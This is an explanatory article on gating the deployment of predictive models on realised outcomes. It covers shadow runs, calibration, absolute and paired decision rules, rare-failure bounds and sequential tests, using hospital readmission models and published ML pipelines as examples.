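# Checking AI predictions against realised outcomes as a condition of deployment

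## What it means to gate deployment on outcomes

A deployment gate is a rule that lets a predictive model enter or stay in service only if it meets stated conditions, such as cost, speed or legal approval. An outcome gate requires the model to predict real cases at least as well as its developers promised. An organisation records the model's predictions, waits until it knows what happened, compares the two, and keeps the model out of service if it falls short.

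The practice has different names in different fields. Banks call it backtesting, hospitals call it a silent trial, and machine-learning engineers call it a shadow run or a champion-challenger test. Terms vary even within machine learning. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain deployed models. Each organisation had its own names for the stages of a release (test, canary, staging, shadow, A/B), and most had one to four stages.

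### A model that predicts readmission

Nurses who plan discharges can follow up only some of the patients they send home, so hospitals would like to know who is likely to come back within 30 days. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from 19,890 discharges in 2017 at a hospital in Yunlin, Taiwan. The model uses a patient's age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis and discharge destination to estimate the probability that the patient will come back to the same hospital within 30 days. That probability is the prediction, and whether the patient came back is the realised outcome, which engineers also call the label.

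The outcome needs as exact a definition as the prediction. Po and colleagues first reported that 9.7% of patients came back, but an audit of the raw fields showed that this figure covered only days 15 to 30. Including days 1 to 14 raised the rate to 20.8%, and they reran the whole analysis. A gate using the old definition would have compared 30-day predictions with only about half of the returns.

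The candidate is the model proposed for deployment, and the incumbent is whatever does the job now. At Yunlin the incumbent is a simple rule that flags high-risk patients. Po and colleagues compared the two on 21,081 discharges from 2018 that were not used to build the model. One of their measures was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The candidate scored 0.816 and the incumbent 0.527. The candidate's average predicted risk was 21.8%, and 20.7% of the patients came back.

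Po and colleagues ask for a shadow run before the hospital considers activating the candidate model, even though it looks ready on those figures. During the run, the hospital would log the model's predictions for current patients, hide them from clinicians, and match them to outcomes.

### Why a good test score is a forecast

The 0.816 measures how well the model ranked patients who left one hospital in 2018, so applying it to patients who will leave next year is a forecast. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) explains that this forecast depends on stored data and live data coming from the same distribution, with no major change in how patients' characteristics relate to the outcome. When that fails, there is a test-live gap, a difference between the model's performance in testing and its later performance on real cases. The usual cause is distribution shift, a change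 between the cases a model was built or tested on and the cases it is now used on.

A model's predictions can become less accurate simply because time passes. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals and found that the share of patients readmitted fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Other things being equal, a model that had learned the 2013 rate would overstate the risk ten years later. Their updating procedure recalibrated the readmission model six times. The Yunlin results were published in 2026 but are based on patients from 2017 and 2018.

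A model can also perform poorly in a new place or on a narrower group of patients. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplies a readmission model with its product. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* reports that the model performed worse in Switzerland and that its predicted probabilities matched the outcomes poorly. *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance* looked at 467 admissions of patients who went home on injected or infused antibiotics. Epic's score at discharge averaged 17.2 for those with an unplanned return and 16.8 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

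A model can also perform worse in live use because data it relied on in testing is not yet available. Shah, Konchak and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)*, built a readmission model and a hospital-mortality model for the same four hospitals in Illinois, tested both on stored records, and then ran both live. Four hours after a patient's arrival, the readmission model had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.71 on stored records, while the mortality model dropped from 0.91 to 0.77. The stored records contained diagnoses that staff had entered during the stay, and most of these were still missing at four hours. Atrial fibrillation on admission, for example, appeared in 23.9% of the stored test records and 3.1% of the live ones. The readmission model relied on fewer such diagnoses, which probably explains why its performance fell less. By discharge, the mortality model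 had recovered to 0.89. Nobody could have told from the test scores alone that the mortality model, which scored higher, would drop further.

Ötles and colleagues found a similar cause at a Michigan hospital. Their infection model's ranking ability fell only slightly in live use, from 0.778 to 0.767, and they traced the drop mainly to how and when data reached the model. Changes in patients and care mattered less, even though the live year fell during the pandemic.

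### Calibration, overconfidence and the wait

A hospital that plans staffing around predicted risks needs calibrated probabilities as well as a correct ranking of patients. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the ranking, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk* reports a test of several heart-attack readmission models at a second hospital, where two of the models that better retained their ranking ability had very poor calibration.

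A model is overconfident when it states higher certainty, or lower error, than the outcomes justify. Log loss, a common penalty for overconfidence, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over all cases. Lower is better. Among the Yunlin patients in the highest risk tier, 81% came back. A model that gave each of them an 81% chance of coming back would have a log loss of 0.49. A model that gave each of them 99% would have a log loss of 0.88, because each patient who did not come back adds 4.6 to its total, while each patient who did lowers the total by only 0.2 relative to the first model.

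A candidate may also beat the incumbent by luck, particularly when the test covers only a few hundred cases. Gates therefore often include a margin by which the candidate must beat the incumbent or the required level.

This arithmetic can't start until the outcomes arrive. The time between a prediction and its known outcome is called the label delay, and for readmission it is up to 30 days. One engineer who spoke to Shankar and colleagues had "no idea" how well models did on live data, because feedback came at least two weeks late and sometimes never. Shah and colleagues could not check their third model, which predicted death within 180 days, on live data because the death records were not yet available when they wrote.

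Every gate needs a default for when evidence is missing or unclear. A gate that fails closed keeps the model out of service during that period and leaves the work to a fallback, such as the incumbent model, a simple rule or a human process. This protects against a false pass, which admits a model that is not good enough, but risks a false block, which stops one that is. The harm from a false block depends on the fallback. At Yunlin the fallback would be the old flag, which carries very little information, since 24.5% of flagged patients came back compared with 19.6% of the others. A false block could therefore do considerable harm there, though probably less than the headline comparison suggests. Much of the candidate's advantage came from patients in a category for planned admissions and discharges, 74% of whom returned, and nurses gain little from a prediction of a return that the hospital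 has itself scheduled. When the model was refitted without that category, its AUROC was 0.726.

### Checkers, test suites and dashboards

Three other safeguards often have similar names. One is an output checker, which inspects each prediction before anyone uses it. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends a separate component that checks format, plausible range, policy rules and consistency with the inputs. At Yunlin, such a component could block a predicted risk of 140%, but it could not detect that a prediction of 30% should have been 15%, because the month being predicted has not happened yet.

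A test suite runs before release, on cases whose answers the developers already have. *Your ML model passed every test* (Pandey, 2026), an engineer's checklist, includes an audit for test cases that leaked into the training data, separate scores for each customer segment, and a few hundred deliberately awkward inputs. These tests catch many faults but can miss one that exists only in the live system. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes software for spotting unusual ship movements, reports a drill in which the live system encoded the candidate model's inputs wrongly. The candidate got a perfect score on the held-out test but failed the shadow run, where its scores differed from the comparison scores by an average of 0.61, against a limit of 0.05. The drill used synthetic data and a toy model, and its design guaranteed the perfect score, so it shows how such a fault can escape testing but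 not how often such faults occur.

The shadow run in that drill also compared scores only with other scores, not with outcomes. This is common. For automatic controllers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a shadow run in which engineers log what the new controller would have done and compare it with what the existing one did. This shows where the two disagree, but not which was right. A shadow run becomes part of an outcome gate only when someone waits for the outcomes, compares the predictions with them, and is prepared to stop the release based on the result.

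An outcome gate includes a plan, written in advance, for what to do when an anomaly is detected. A monitoring dashboard may show outcomes without giving anyone the, power to stop a deployment. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, compared a Tennessee hospital's stored readmission predictions from January 2018 to March 2022 with what happened, month by month. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years and may have begun to fall towards the end. A falling ratio could mean that better care was keeping patients at home, or that the model had started to overstate their risk. Davis, Walsh and Matheny conclude that monitoring is insufficient unless the people in charge can tell when a decline calls for action. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring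 of Deployed AI Systems*, report a similar complaint from workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, where a participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### Where a gate can stand

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a paper on models that detect network intrusions, places the deployment gate after the event that prompts a new model and before that model replaces the old one. It distinguishes this from a retraining gate, which determines whether to build a new model at all. In practice, a deployment gate can be placed at three points.

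A model can be checked after a shadow run and before service, so that its early errors harm nobody because nobody acts on its predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a case in which the outcomes took unusually long to arrive. In September 2022, researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of homelessness within a year. The existing process went on deciding who received rental assistance, so the model helped nobody during that year. By the following August, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, and earlier tests had implied about 20. The sample was too small to show close agreement, since a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 31% would fit the result. Twelve people on the list did receive rental assistance, which may have averted some of the predicted cases. The researchers planned a randomised trial as the next step.

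**During a limited release**, the candidate handles a small share of real cases, which engineers call a canary release, or splits the cases with the incumbent in an A/B test. A hospital might start with one ward. This limits the harm from a bad model to that ward, but the harm lasts as long as the label delay, and a month of discharges would go by before the first full set of outcomes was in. Software teams often rely on faster signals. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) says a canary release compares quality, latency and cost. Rollback also needs testing. Pandey has seen teams discover during an incident that an "instant" rollback took 40 minutes and three approvals. In a second *Harbormaster* drill, the software returned all traffic to the incumbent after an alarm at the 25% stage, but the drill injected the alarm, so it tested only the return.

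An outcome gate can apply to a model already in service, with the power to withdraw it. Bank rules that remove approval from failing risk models work this way. Such a gate can catch shifts that began long after release, but it acts after people have already relied on the bad predictions. Hospitals also withdraw models, with or without a formal gate. Davis, Dorn and colleagues report that alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43% in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the model was temporarily taken out of use. Their account doesn't mention any comparison with outcomes, so it is an example of withdrawal but not of an outcome gate.

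### Who decides, and what the evidence consists of

At any of these points, software may apply the rule, or people may look at the figures and decide. *AI Application Operations* (2026) allows the decision to be made by a project manager with a data scientist's support, or automatically against agreed service levels. Shankar and colleagues had expected to find automation. The engineers they studied did automate retraining, but reviewed the results themselves and supervised each move from one stage to the next. Who or what made the decision affects how to interpret any reported success. If a committee kept a bad model out of service after seeing its shadow results, the comparison was useful, but the case is weak evidence of what a fixed rule would have done.

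Evidence on outcome gates comes in four kinds. Statistical theory gives a rule's error rates under stated assumptions, and those rates are only as reliable as the assumptions. Replay experiments run a gate over historical data with known outcomes; *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) does this with cryptocurrency markets. Replays allow many trials under identical conditions, but they don't capture committees overriding the gate or predictions changing patients' treatment. Observations of deployed systems include both, but usually lack a comparison group. Case reports describe individual models that someone stopped. They can show that a check worked at least once, but they are a poor guide to how often it works, because a bad model that passes unnoticed goes unreported.

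## The parts of a gate and the rule by which it decides

An outcome gate consists of a record of predictions, a way to match them to outcomes, a score, a threshold, a fallback and a final decision that somebody may overrule. A team that leaves out one of these parts may not notice, because the remaining parts still produce a number.

### From the prediction to the decision

The software should store each prediction when the model makes it, with the time, the model version and the inputs it used, and nobody should be able to edit the entry afterwards. Without this record, a team has to recompute the predictions later, often from data that staff have since completed. The mortality model that Shah and colleagues ran in Illinois did worse in live use because staff had not yet entered many of the diagnoses. A team that recomputed the model's predictions from the completed records would have missed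 the drop in performance.

Scoring then has to wait until the outcomes have matured, meaning that every case has had time to produce one. A patient who returns on day 5 has an outcome that day, but one who stays at home has none until day 30. A hospital that scored each case as soon as it had an outcome would at first score only the patients who came back, which would make almost any model appear to understate the risk. The team also needs a rule for cases whose outcome never arrives, because dropping them would limit the score to patients who were easy to follow.

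The team should choose the scoring rule before anyone sees results, because models can rank differently under different rules, and a team that chooses afterwards can choose the winner. Suppose a candidate gives 90% confidence to each of 400 predictions and is right on 328 of them, or 82%. The incumbent gives 80% confidence to each prediction on the same cases and is right on 320, or 80%. The candidate wins on accuracy by two percentage points. It narrowly loses on log loss, where lower is better, by 0.5009 to 0.5004, because it gave 90% confidence to each of its 72 wrong predictions.

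The threshold and the margin belong in the same advance plan. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a model and sees it score 82% will find reasons to set the threshold at 80%. For this reason, *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* fixed the margin for its trading experiment before the test period began.

Most gates need two options besides admitting or rejecting a model, because some results are too unclear to justify either. The team can hold the model in its shadow run while more outcomes arrive, or limit its use, for example to one ward or to cases that a person will also review. Rejecting a model already in service means withdrawing it, so somebody needs the authority and the technical means to do that.

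A gate works only if there is a fallback. If engineers have switched off the old model, or the staff who did the job by hand have moved on, blocking the candidate means stopping the service, and managers will often prefer a doubtful model to no service. The team should score the fallback on the same cases, since it may have got worse too.

People will sometimes overrule the result, occasionally with good reason. The override log should record who did so, why, what the figures were and how the model then performed. Without it, nobody can tell later whether the rule or a committee kept a model out, and exceptions can become routine. Later outcomes show when a model was wrongly passed, but neither they nor the log will usually show when one was wrongly blocked, because a blocked model never handles a case. The team needs another way to find these errors. Keeping blocked models in a shadow run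 for a few more months would reveal some of them.

### An absolute rule and a paired rule

An absolute rule compares the candidate with a fixed target. It admits the model if

p̂ − z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n) ≥ T

Here n is the number of cases, p̂ is the share the model got right, and T is the target. The constant z sets the confidence level, and a value of 1.645 gives one-sided 95% confidence. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound, roughly the worst reliability still compatible with the results. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to AI agents that do office work.

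Suppose the target is 75%. The candidate that was right on 328 of 400 cases has a lower bound of 78.8%, so it passes. A candidate that was right on 33 of 40 has a slightly better raw score, 82.5%, but its lower bound is 72.6%, so it fails. The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are few cases or almost no errors, a problem that exact binomial bounds avoid.

A paired rule compares the candidate with the incumbent on the same cases. It admits the candidate if

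(1/n) × Σ (incumbent's loss on case i − candidate's loss on case i) ≥ m

where the loss is a penalty such as log loss and m is the margin. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* uses this form. A positive margin doesn't by itself protect against luck, since a small sample can produce a large average difference. A stricter version requires a lower confidence bound on the difference to exceed the margin.

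Pairing makes small differences easier to detect because a case that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the candidate's 328 correct predictions and the incumbent's 320 came from separate sets of 400 cases, the two-point difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points and would be weak evidence that the candidate is better. If both models handled the same 400 cases, and there were only 16 where one was right and the other wrong, with the candidate right on 12 of those, the standard error would be about one point.

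It makes sense to apply both rules, because each covers a weakness in the other. A paired rule can admit a poor model because the incumbent is even worse. At Yunlin, the old flag ranked patients barely better than chance, so beating it is little evidence that a new model is good. A paired rule that tolerates small losses also allows a slow decline. If each new model may be half a point worse than the last, ten replacements can lower performance by five points. An absolute rule prevents this by setting a fixed minimum. However, it can admit a model that meets the target but is worse than the one it replaces, and it can block a good model after an unusually difficult month.

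### When there are too few cases

A gate can also test whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate. The candidate assigned a probability of 90% to each of 400 predictions. If that probability were accurate, the share of correct predictions would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. Only 82% were correct, which is 8 points, or 5.3 standard errors, below 90%. An accurately calibrated model would score this low about once in a million tests, so the gate blocks the candidate.

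This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 400 predictions concerned only 100 patients, and the four predictions about each patient were always right or wrong together, the test would effectively have 100 cases. The standard error would double to 3 points and the shortfall would be 2.7 standard errors, which is still strong evidence but much weaker than if the cases were independent.

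A result of 33 right out of 40 is inconclusive. If the claimed reliability of 90% is correct, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the shortfall of 7.5 points is only 1.6 standard errors. A model that was right 90% of the time would do this badly in about one test in ten. The result fits a true reliability anywhere from about 68% to 91%, so the model could be as good as claimed or much worse.

Whether this model is deployed now depends on the gate's default. A gate that blocks only when the results contradict the claim would let the model through, while one that fails closed would keep it out until the results support the claim.

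Waiting for more cases can cause avoidable errors. Suppose the organisation handles 40 cases a month, so that reaching 400 takes another nine months, and the fallback handles the 360 cases in between. If the fallback is right 75% of the time and the candidate 90%, failing closed causes about 54 avoidable errors. If the candidate is actually right 82% of the time, failing closed still causes about 25, even though the candidate's stated reliability was too high. If the fallback is right 85% of the time, holding back a 90% candidate causes about 18 errors, while holding back an 82% candidate prevents about 11.

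A model can therefore fall short of its stated confidence and still be the best option available. The sensible response is then to correct that confidence from 90% to about 82% and test the model again. The second test needs new cases because the team used the old ones to make the correction. Chatrath and colleagues also require new cases after any change made in response to test results. The team could check the results monthly instead of waiting for all 400, but repeated checks cause more false alarms unless the rule accounts for the repetition.

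### Trading false passes for false blocks

Raising the threshold keeps out more bad models and also more good ones. Suppose an organisation wants to admit models that are right 90% of the time and exclude models that are right 85% of the time. It tests each candidate on 400 independent cases and requires a minimum number of correct predictions. Binomial arithmetic gives these error rates:

| Correct predictions required | 85% model gets in (false pass) | 90% model stays out (false block) |
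|---|---:|---:|
| 340 (85%) | 53% | under 0.1% |
| 348 (87%) | 15% | 2% |
| 352 (88%) | 5% | 8% |
| 356 (89%) | 1% | 22% |
| 360 (90%) | 0.2% | 46% |

If the threshold is set at 90%, the reliability the organisation hopes for, the gate will block nearly half of the models that are in fact 90% reliable. The threshold therefore has to be somewhat lower, and how much lower depends on whether a false block or a false pass does more harm. A hospital with a good manual process can block often without much harm, but one whose fallback is close to guesswork should accept more risk of a false pass.

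Testing on more cases reduces both errors. With only 40 cases, no threshold makes both of them small. If the gate requires 36 correct predictions, for example, the 85% model would pass 26% of the time and the 90% model would fail 37% of the time.

The table also doesn't show what share of admitted models are bad, because that depends on the candidates. If nine out of ten candidates are 85% models and the rest are 90% models, a gate that requires 352 correct predictions will still admit about one bad model for every two good ones. Better development or stricter screening before the gate would help more than a small change to the threshold.

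### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A model may complete 300 cases without a severe failure and still have a severe failure rate of about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula, known as the rule of three, for surgeons who report no complications. If an event has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

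If each case has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher value would make a clean record unlikely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact solution as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately 3/n. For 300 cases, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%.

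The usual formula for a standard error does not work when no failures are observed. The estimated failure rate is then zero and so is its standard error, which seems to imply perfect certainty. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximate methods do not apply to this case and that researchers often leave out the confidence interval.

For rare and severe failures, the number of cases required soon becomes impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a single failure. The Yunlin hospital had 21,081 discharges in its 2018 test set, so even with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 7,000. If one failure occurs, showing a rate below 1% takes about 475 cases instead of 300.

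A zero-failure rule also often blocks acceptable models. If a gate requires 300 cases in a row without a failure, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes only 5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.2% still fails 45% of the time.

Some statisticians object to basing decisions on such cautious limits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that upper 95% bounds can give poor results when people use them in later calculations, and that it is better to include existing knowledge about the likely rate. Suppose an incumbent has failed 15 times in 30,000 cases, a rate of 0.05%, and a candidate has no failures in 300, which gives an upper limit of about 1%. A gate that compares these two figures would treat the candidate as twenty times worse, mostly because it is new. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating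 safety signals* reports a similar problem in drug regulation, where guidance favours the rule of three for side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and this can make some of them look more frequent than they are.

The objection is right about ranking models, but prior knowledge can't replace evidence about a new kind of failure. If a model differs greatly from earlier ones, their record may predict its failures poorly. An outcome gate can rule out common severe failures, but for rare ones the organisation has to rely on other measures, such as stress tests, human review of high-stakes cases, or a release small enough that one failure does limited damage.

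### Two early automated gates

Google's TFX, short for TensorFlow Extended, is a software platform for training models and putting them into service. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes how the platform handled models that Google retrained continuously. The platform compared each new model's prediction quality with a fixed threshold, which is an absolute rule, and with a baseline such as the model then in service, which is a paired rule. If the new model failed either check, the platform automatically withheld it, alerted the product team, and left the old model in service as the fallback.

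TFX teams tested models offline on examples held back from training and ran A/B tests on live users separately, so TFX did not use an outcome gate in the full sense. TensorFlow's documentation for the component that makes the comparison, *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, likewise describes a test on existing examples set aside for evaluation. A model that passes receives a "blessing", which a separate component checks for before releasing the model.

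Held-out data can contain the same faults as training data. Baylor and colleagues give the example of training data that accidentally include the answer, so that the model does well in validation but badly in service, where the answer is missing. Google Play had a milder version of this problem. Several inputs that were always present in training were always missing from the live logs. Engineers found this by comparing the logs with the training data, and an A/B test showed that fixing it raised app installations on the store's main page by 2%. A test on held-out examples that also contained those inputs would probably have missed the problem.

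Google's engineers also had trouble choosing thresholds. Tight thresholds set off so many alerts over small, normal changes that teams learned to ignore the alerts, while loose ones risked missing real faults. The engineers found that most bugs caused drops large enough for even loose thresholds to catch, though they acknowledge that they may have missed subtler bugs. At Google Play, comparing new models with the current one prevented the accidental release of half-trained models. Baylor and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so it is evidence that the check caught gross faults, but not modest losses of accuracy.

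At first, no product team asked for the gate, and few turned it on when the engineers explained it, partly because a failed check could leave them with an older model. They changed their minds after a problem in production that validation could have prevented. Google then planned to turn validation on by default.

The other early design dealt with how many cases a test needs. Software teams use continuous integration, in which every change to shared code sets off automatic tests. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) extended this to models. A user writes a condition, for example that the new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, and states the acceptable error and required confidence. The system, ease.ml/ci, calculates how many labelled examples the test needs.

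Their starting point was Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value whatever the data look like. For a quantity between 0 and 1, it gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 46,000 labels. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number. Reusing the test set adds to it as well, because each pass or fail gives developers a hint about the test data. If they see every result, measuring 32 successive models takes about 157,000 labels.

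As with paired rules, the main reduction in labelling came from the two models agreeing on most cases. If a new model changes at most 10% of the old one's predictions, the difference in accuracy can't vary much from case to case, so a smaller sample is enough. Only the cases where the models disagree need labels, since the others can't change the difference. Together these steps reduced the requirement to 2,188 labels per new model, about three hours' work at five seconds each.

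The system calculated a confidence interval and returned true, false or, when the evidence was unclear, unknown. Users could set the gate to count unknown as a failure, to avoid false passes, or as a pass, to avoid false blocks. Renggli and colleagues found that users mostly wanted to avoid false blocks when the gate was a minimum-quality check for obvious mistakes, and to avoid false passes when they required each release to improve on the last.

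In a trial on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text, the simple method would have needed 44,268 labels to keep the error within two points. The improved method worked with the 5,509 that were available. All three versions of the test kept the seventh model in place and rejected the eighth, although the developer would have preferred it. Accuracy on the test data supported the rejection.

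This test also used labelled examples rather than live outcomes, and Renggli and colleagues state that the system could not detect a shift in the data. Their calculation also assumes that people can produce labels quickly. At two seconds per example, two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day, but readmissions can be recorded only as they happen. At Yunlin's 2018 rate, collecting 46,000 outcomes would take more than two years.

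### What current pipelines check

Both forms of the rule are now standard features of machine-learning software. MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models, lets a team set a fixed threshold, a minimum absolute improvement over a baseline, or a minimum relative one. The team chooses the numbers, and a careless choice can make the gate almost meaningless. The sample configuration in TensorFlow's documentation requires at least 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question and no real drop in accuracy from the previous model. On the first run there is no previous model, so the software ignores the second condition, and random guessing would pass about half the time. A practitioner surveyed for *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) said that best practices were "less defined" for machine learning than for other software.

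Large companies increasingly add a shadow run on live cases. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, calls this a dark rollout, and its engineers argue that only live traffic can confirm whether a model behaves correctly. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards the company introduced in the first half of 2025. By then, more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning had a shadow run. New models start with a small share of traffic, and software restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use pass set limits. In high-risk cases the company can block a release.

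Most of these automatic checks don't wait for outcomes. Uber's default shadow run mainly checks for prediction drift, a change in the pattern of the model's predictions. This gives a result within minutes, but comparing predictions alone can't show whether a change is an improvement or a fault. Teams can add their own tests, and some run experiments that measure outcomes, such as the share of users who complete a purchase. Uber's safety score gives those teams full credit for having done a shadow run.

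## How a gap between test and live results is detected

When a model performs worse in live use than in testing, the remedy depends on the cause. Engineers can repair a broken data feed, but if a disease has changed, a hospital may need a new model. Most gaps have one or more of four causes: a flawed test, a mismatch between the test and live pipelines, a change in the inputs, or a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

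### Causes and their traces

A test is flawed if its cases or answers leaked into the training data, or if the team tried so many versions on the same cases that the chosen one partly fits the quirks of those cases (a form of overfitting). In both situations, the model scores lower from its first day in service, even though the live cases look just like the test cases. It usually also scores lower on old cases that nobody used in development, so a team can confirm the problem without waiting for new outcomes. That check doesn't detect an input that contains the answer. The usual clue to this problem is a single input that predicts implausibly well, such as a code that staff enter only after a patient has come back.

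Pipelines are mismatched when they prepare the same case differently, as at the Illinois hospitals, where most diagnoses were missing when the live model ran. Engineers can detect a mismatch without outcome data by sending one case through both pipelines and comparing the inputs field by field. Uber requires the same rule for filling in missing values in training and in live use. It also tells teams not to hide a missing value behind a placeholder constant, because a zero that means "unknown" looks like a real measurement.

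Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases that leaves the expected outcome for a given case the same. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If 80% of the test patients were younger, its test error was 8%. If half of the live patients are older, its error rises to 12.5%, even though it is as accurate as before within each age group. A team can check for this by reweighting the test results to match the live mix. If the reweighted error matches the live error, the new mix probably explains the gap.

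If the live error is 12.5% and the mix is still 80 to 20, the model must have become less accurate within at least one group. If the pipelines match, the likely cause is concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of shift using a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. An influx of young adults doesn't harm the model's accuracy, because the training data contained many of them and their risk is easy to predict. An influx of patients much older than those in the training data can harm it, and so can a new microbe that is especially severe in children, even if the mix of ages stays the same.

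Reweighting can't estimate the error for a type of patient missing from the test set. And if patients change in a way that nobody records, such as having less help at home, the result looks just like a concept shift.

### Calibration tables and subgroups

Once outcomes arrive, a team can make a calibration table. It groups the predictions by stated probability and compares each group's probability with the share of events that happened. Here is an invented example for 1,000 discharged patients:

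| Stated risk of return | Patients | Expected returns | Actual returns | Actual share | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 24 | 6% | 1 point |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 75 | 25% | 5 points |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 99 | 49.5% | 0.5 points |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 62 | 62% | 18 points |

The model is overconfident. It understates the low risks and greatly overstates the highest ones. A check of the total would not reveal this, because the model predicted 260 returns and 260 patients came back.

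The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average difference weighted by the number of patients in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 18, or 3.8 percentage points. This low average can obscure the largest difference, 18 points, which is among the patients nurses would call first. The standard error in that group is 4 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

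The calibration error also can't fall below zero, so random variation pushes it up. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 1.8 points on a table like this one, and more if the team used narrower groups. A gate that required an error below 1 point would block most perfectly calibrated models.

Errors can cancel within a row as well. Suppose the 200 patients with a stated risk of 50% were split equally between two wards, and 35 patients from the first ward returned and 64 from the second. The row would show 99 returns against an expected 100, even though the model overstated the risk by 15 percentage points on the first ward and understated it by 14 on the second. Teams therefore repeat the table for important subgroups, such as wards, age bands or hospitals.

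Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team checks 20 separate subgroups, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per subgroup keeps that chance below 5%, but then a small subgroup will trigger an alarm only if the model is badly wrong about it.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the team runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. If the team runs it every morning and stops the first time the result looks bad, the rate is much higher. A good model's measured error varies by chance around its true value, and each extra check makes it more likely that the team will see a high value and stop.

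Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, used a simulation at Netflix to measure how often repeated testing raises false alarms. They generated two streams of data with no real difference between them and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. In 100 runs, two standard tests at the 5% significance level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 runs. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, raised none.

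The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm allowance among all the checks, but it becomes too strict. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers two ways to do this when checking continues indefinitely. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the thirtieth may have a false-alarm rate of only about one in 21 billion. If the allowance shrinks with the square of the number of checks, the thirtieth gets about one in 30,000. Both are stricter than necessary because they ignore how much data successive checks share. With daily checks, for example, Tuesday's result uses Monday's data plus a few new cases.

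### A test built as a bet

One type of sequential test works like a series of bets against the model's promise. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1. After each outcome, the stake changes by this rule:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (loss − promised loss))

The loss is between 0 and 1, and the bettor must choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the outcome. The stake grows when the loss is above the promised level and shrinks when the loss is below it.

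Suppose developers promise that a model will be wrong at most 10% of the time. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If λ is 10/9, each wrong prediction doubles the stake and each right one reduces it by a ninth. A stake of 1 falls to 0.79 after two right predictions, and a wrong one then raises it to 1.58.

If the model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the model is better than promised, the bettor loses money on average. Either way, the stake is unlikely to grow very large, so if it does, that is evidence against the promise.

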